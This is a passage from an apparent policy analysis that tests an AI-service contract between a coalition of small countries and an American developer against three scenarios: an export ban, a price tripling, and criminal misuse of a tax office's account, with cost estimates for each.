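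The American government loses nothing during the first 30 days of a ban, because the members' concessions lapse only after that. With a shorter limit, it would lose the concessions even in a brief ban, but it would also be less willing to sign. If the ban lasted 90 days, the developer would lose nearly $30 million and the American government would go two months without the inspections. The chips that run the backup would keep working, although the coalition might be unable to replace any that failed.

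### A tripling of the price

Now suppose the American developer triples its list price. The coalition's share of the service would cost $360 million a year at the new price, and the coalition would still pay $180 million even with the promise of half the home price. The limit on the cost of the fixed tasks protects the coalition by allowing its bill to rise by only 10%, from $60 million to $66 million.

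If the developer has spare chips, it will probably keep to the contract. By the earlier estimates, serving the coalition costs it $46 million, so it still makes $20 million. If chips are scarce, it might sell the same capacity to other customers for up to $360 million. The $15 million in the bank would not stop it. But it would also owe the full cost of a replacement, which could reach $294 million a year. The coalition might need a year or more to collect, and small members may not be able to wait that long.

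The developer could also cut costs without openly breaking the contract, by answering more slowly or using a smaller model. The joint office should therefore check the quality of the answers whenever it measures the cost of the tasks.

### A misuse incident in one member state

In the third case, criminals steal a password from a tax office in one of the small countries and use the model to break into a bank in another. The developer closes the account at once and cuts off the tax office a day later. Its 3,000 employees switch to the open-weight backup, which they have practised using. The rest of the government and the other 19 countries keep their access. The coalition gets no compensation, because no government ordered the suspension and the developer did not break the contract.

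The tax office also loses some privacy, since investigators have to open its logs, which may contain taxpayers' records. The bank loses the most, and the term sheet gives it no claim against anyone. Members could add a rule that the tax office pays if it skipped the required checks and the developer pays if its safeguards missed a known technique. Developers would resist, but the rule would give them and the tax office a reason to be careful.

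The US government might still respond by barring the whole country or all twenty countries. The terms for an export ban would then apply, and the developer would owe compensation for every day the ban lasted. The developer would therefore have a financial reason to persuade the government that closing one tax office's accounts was enough.
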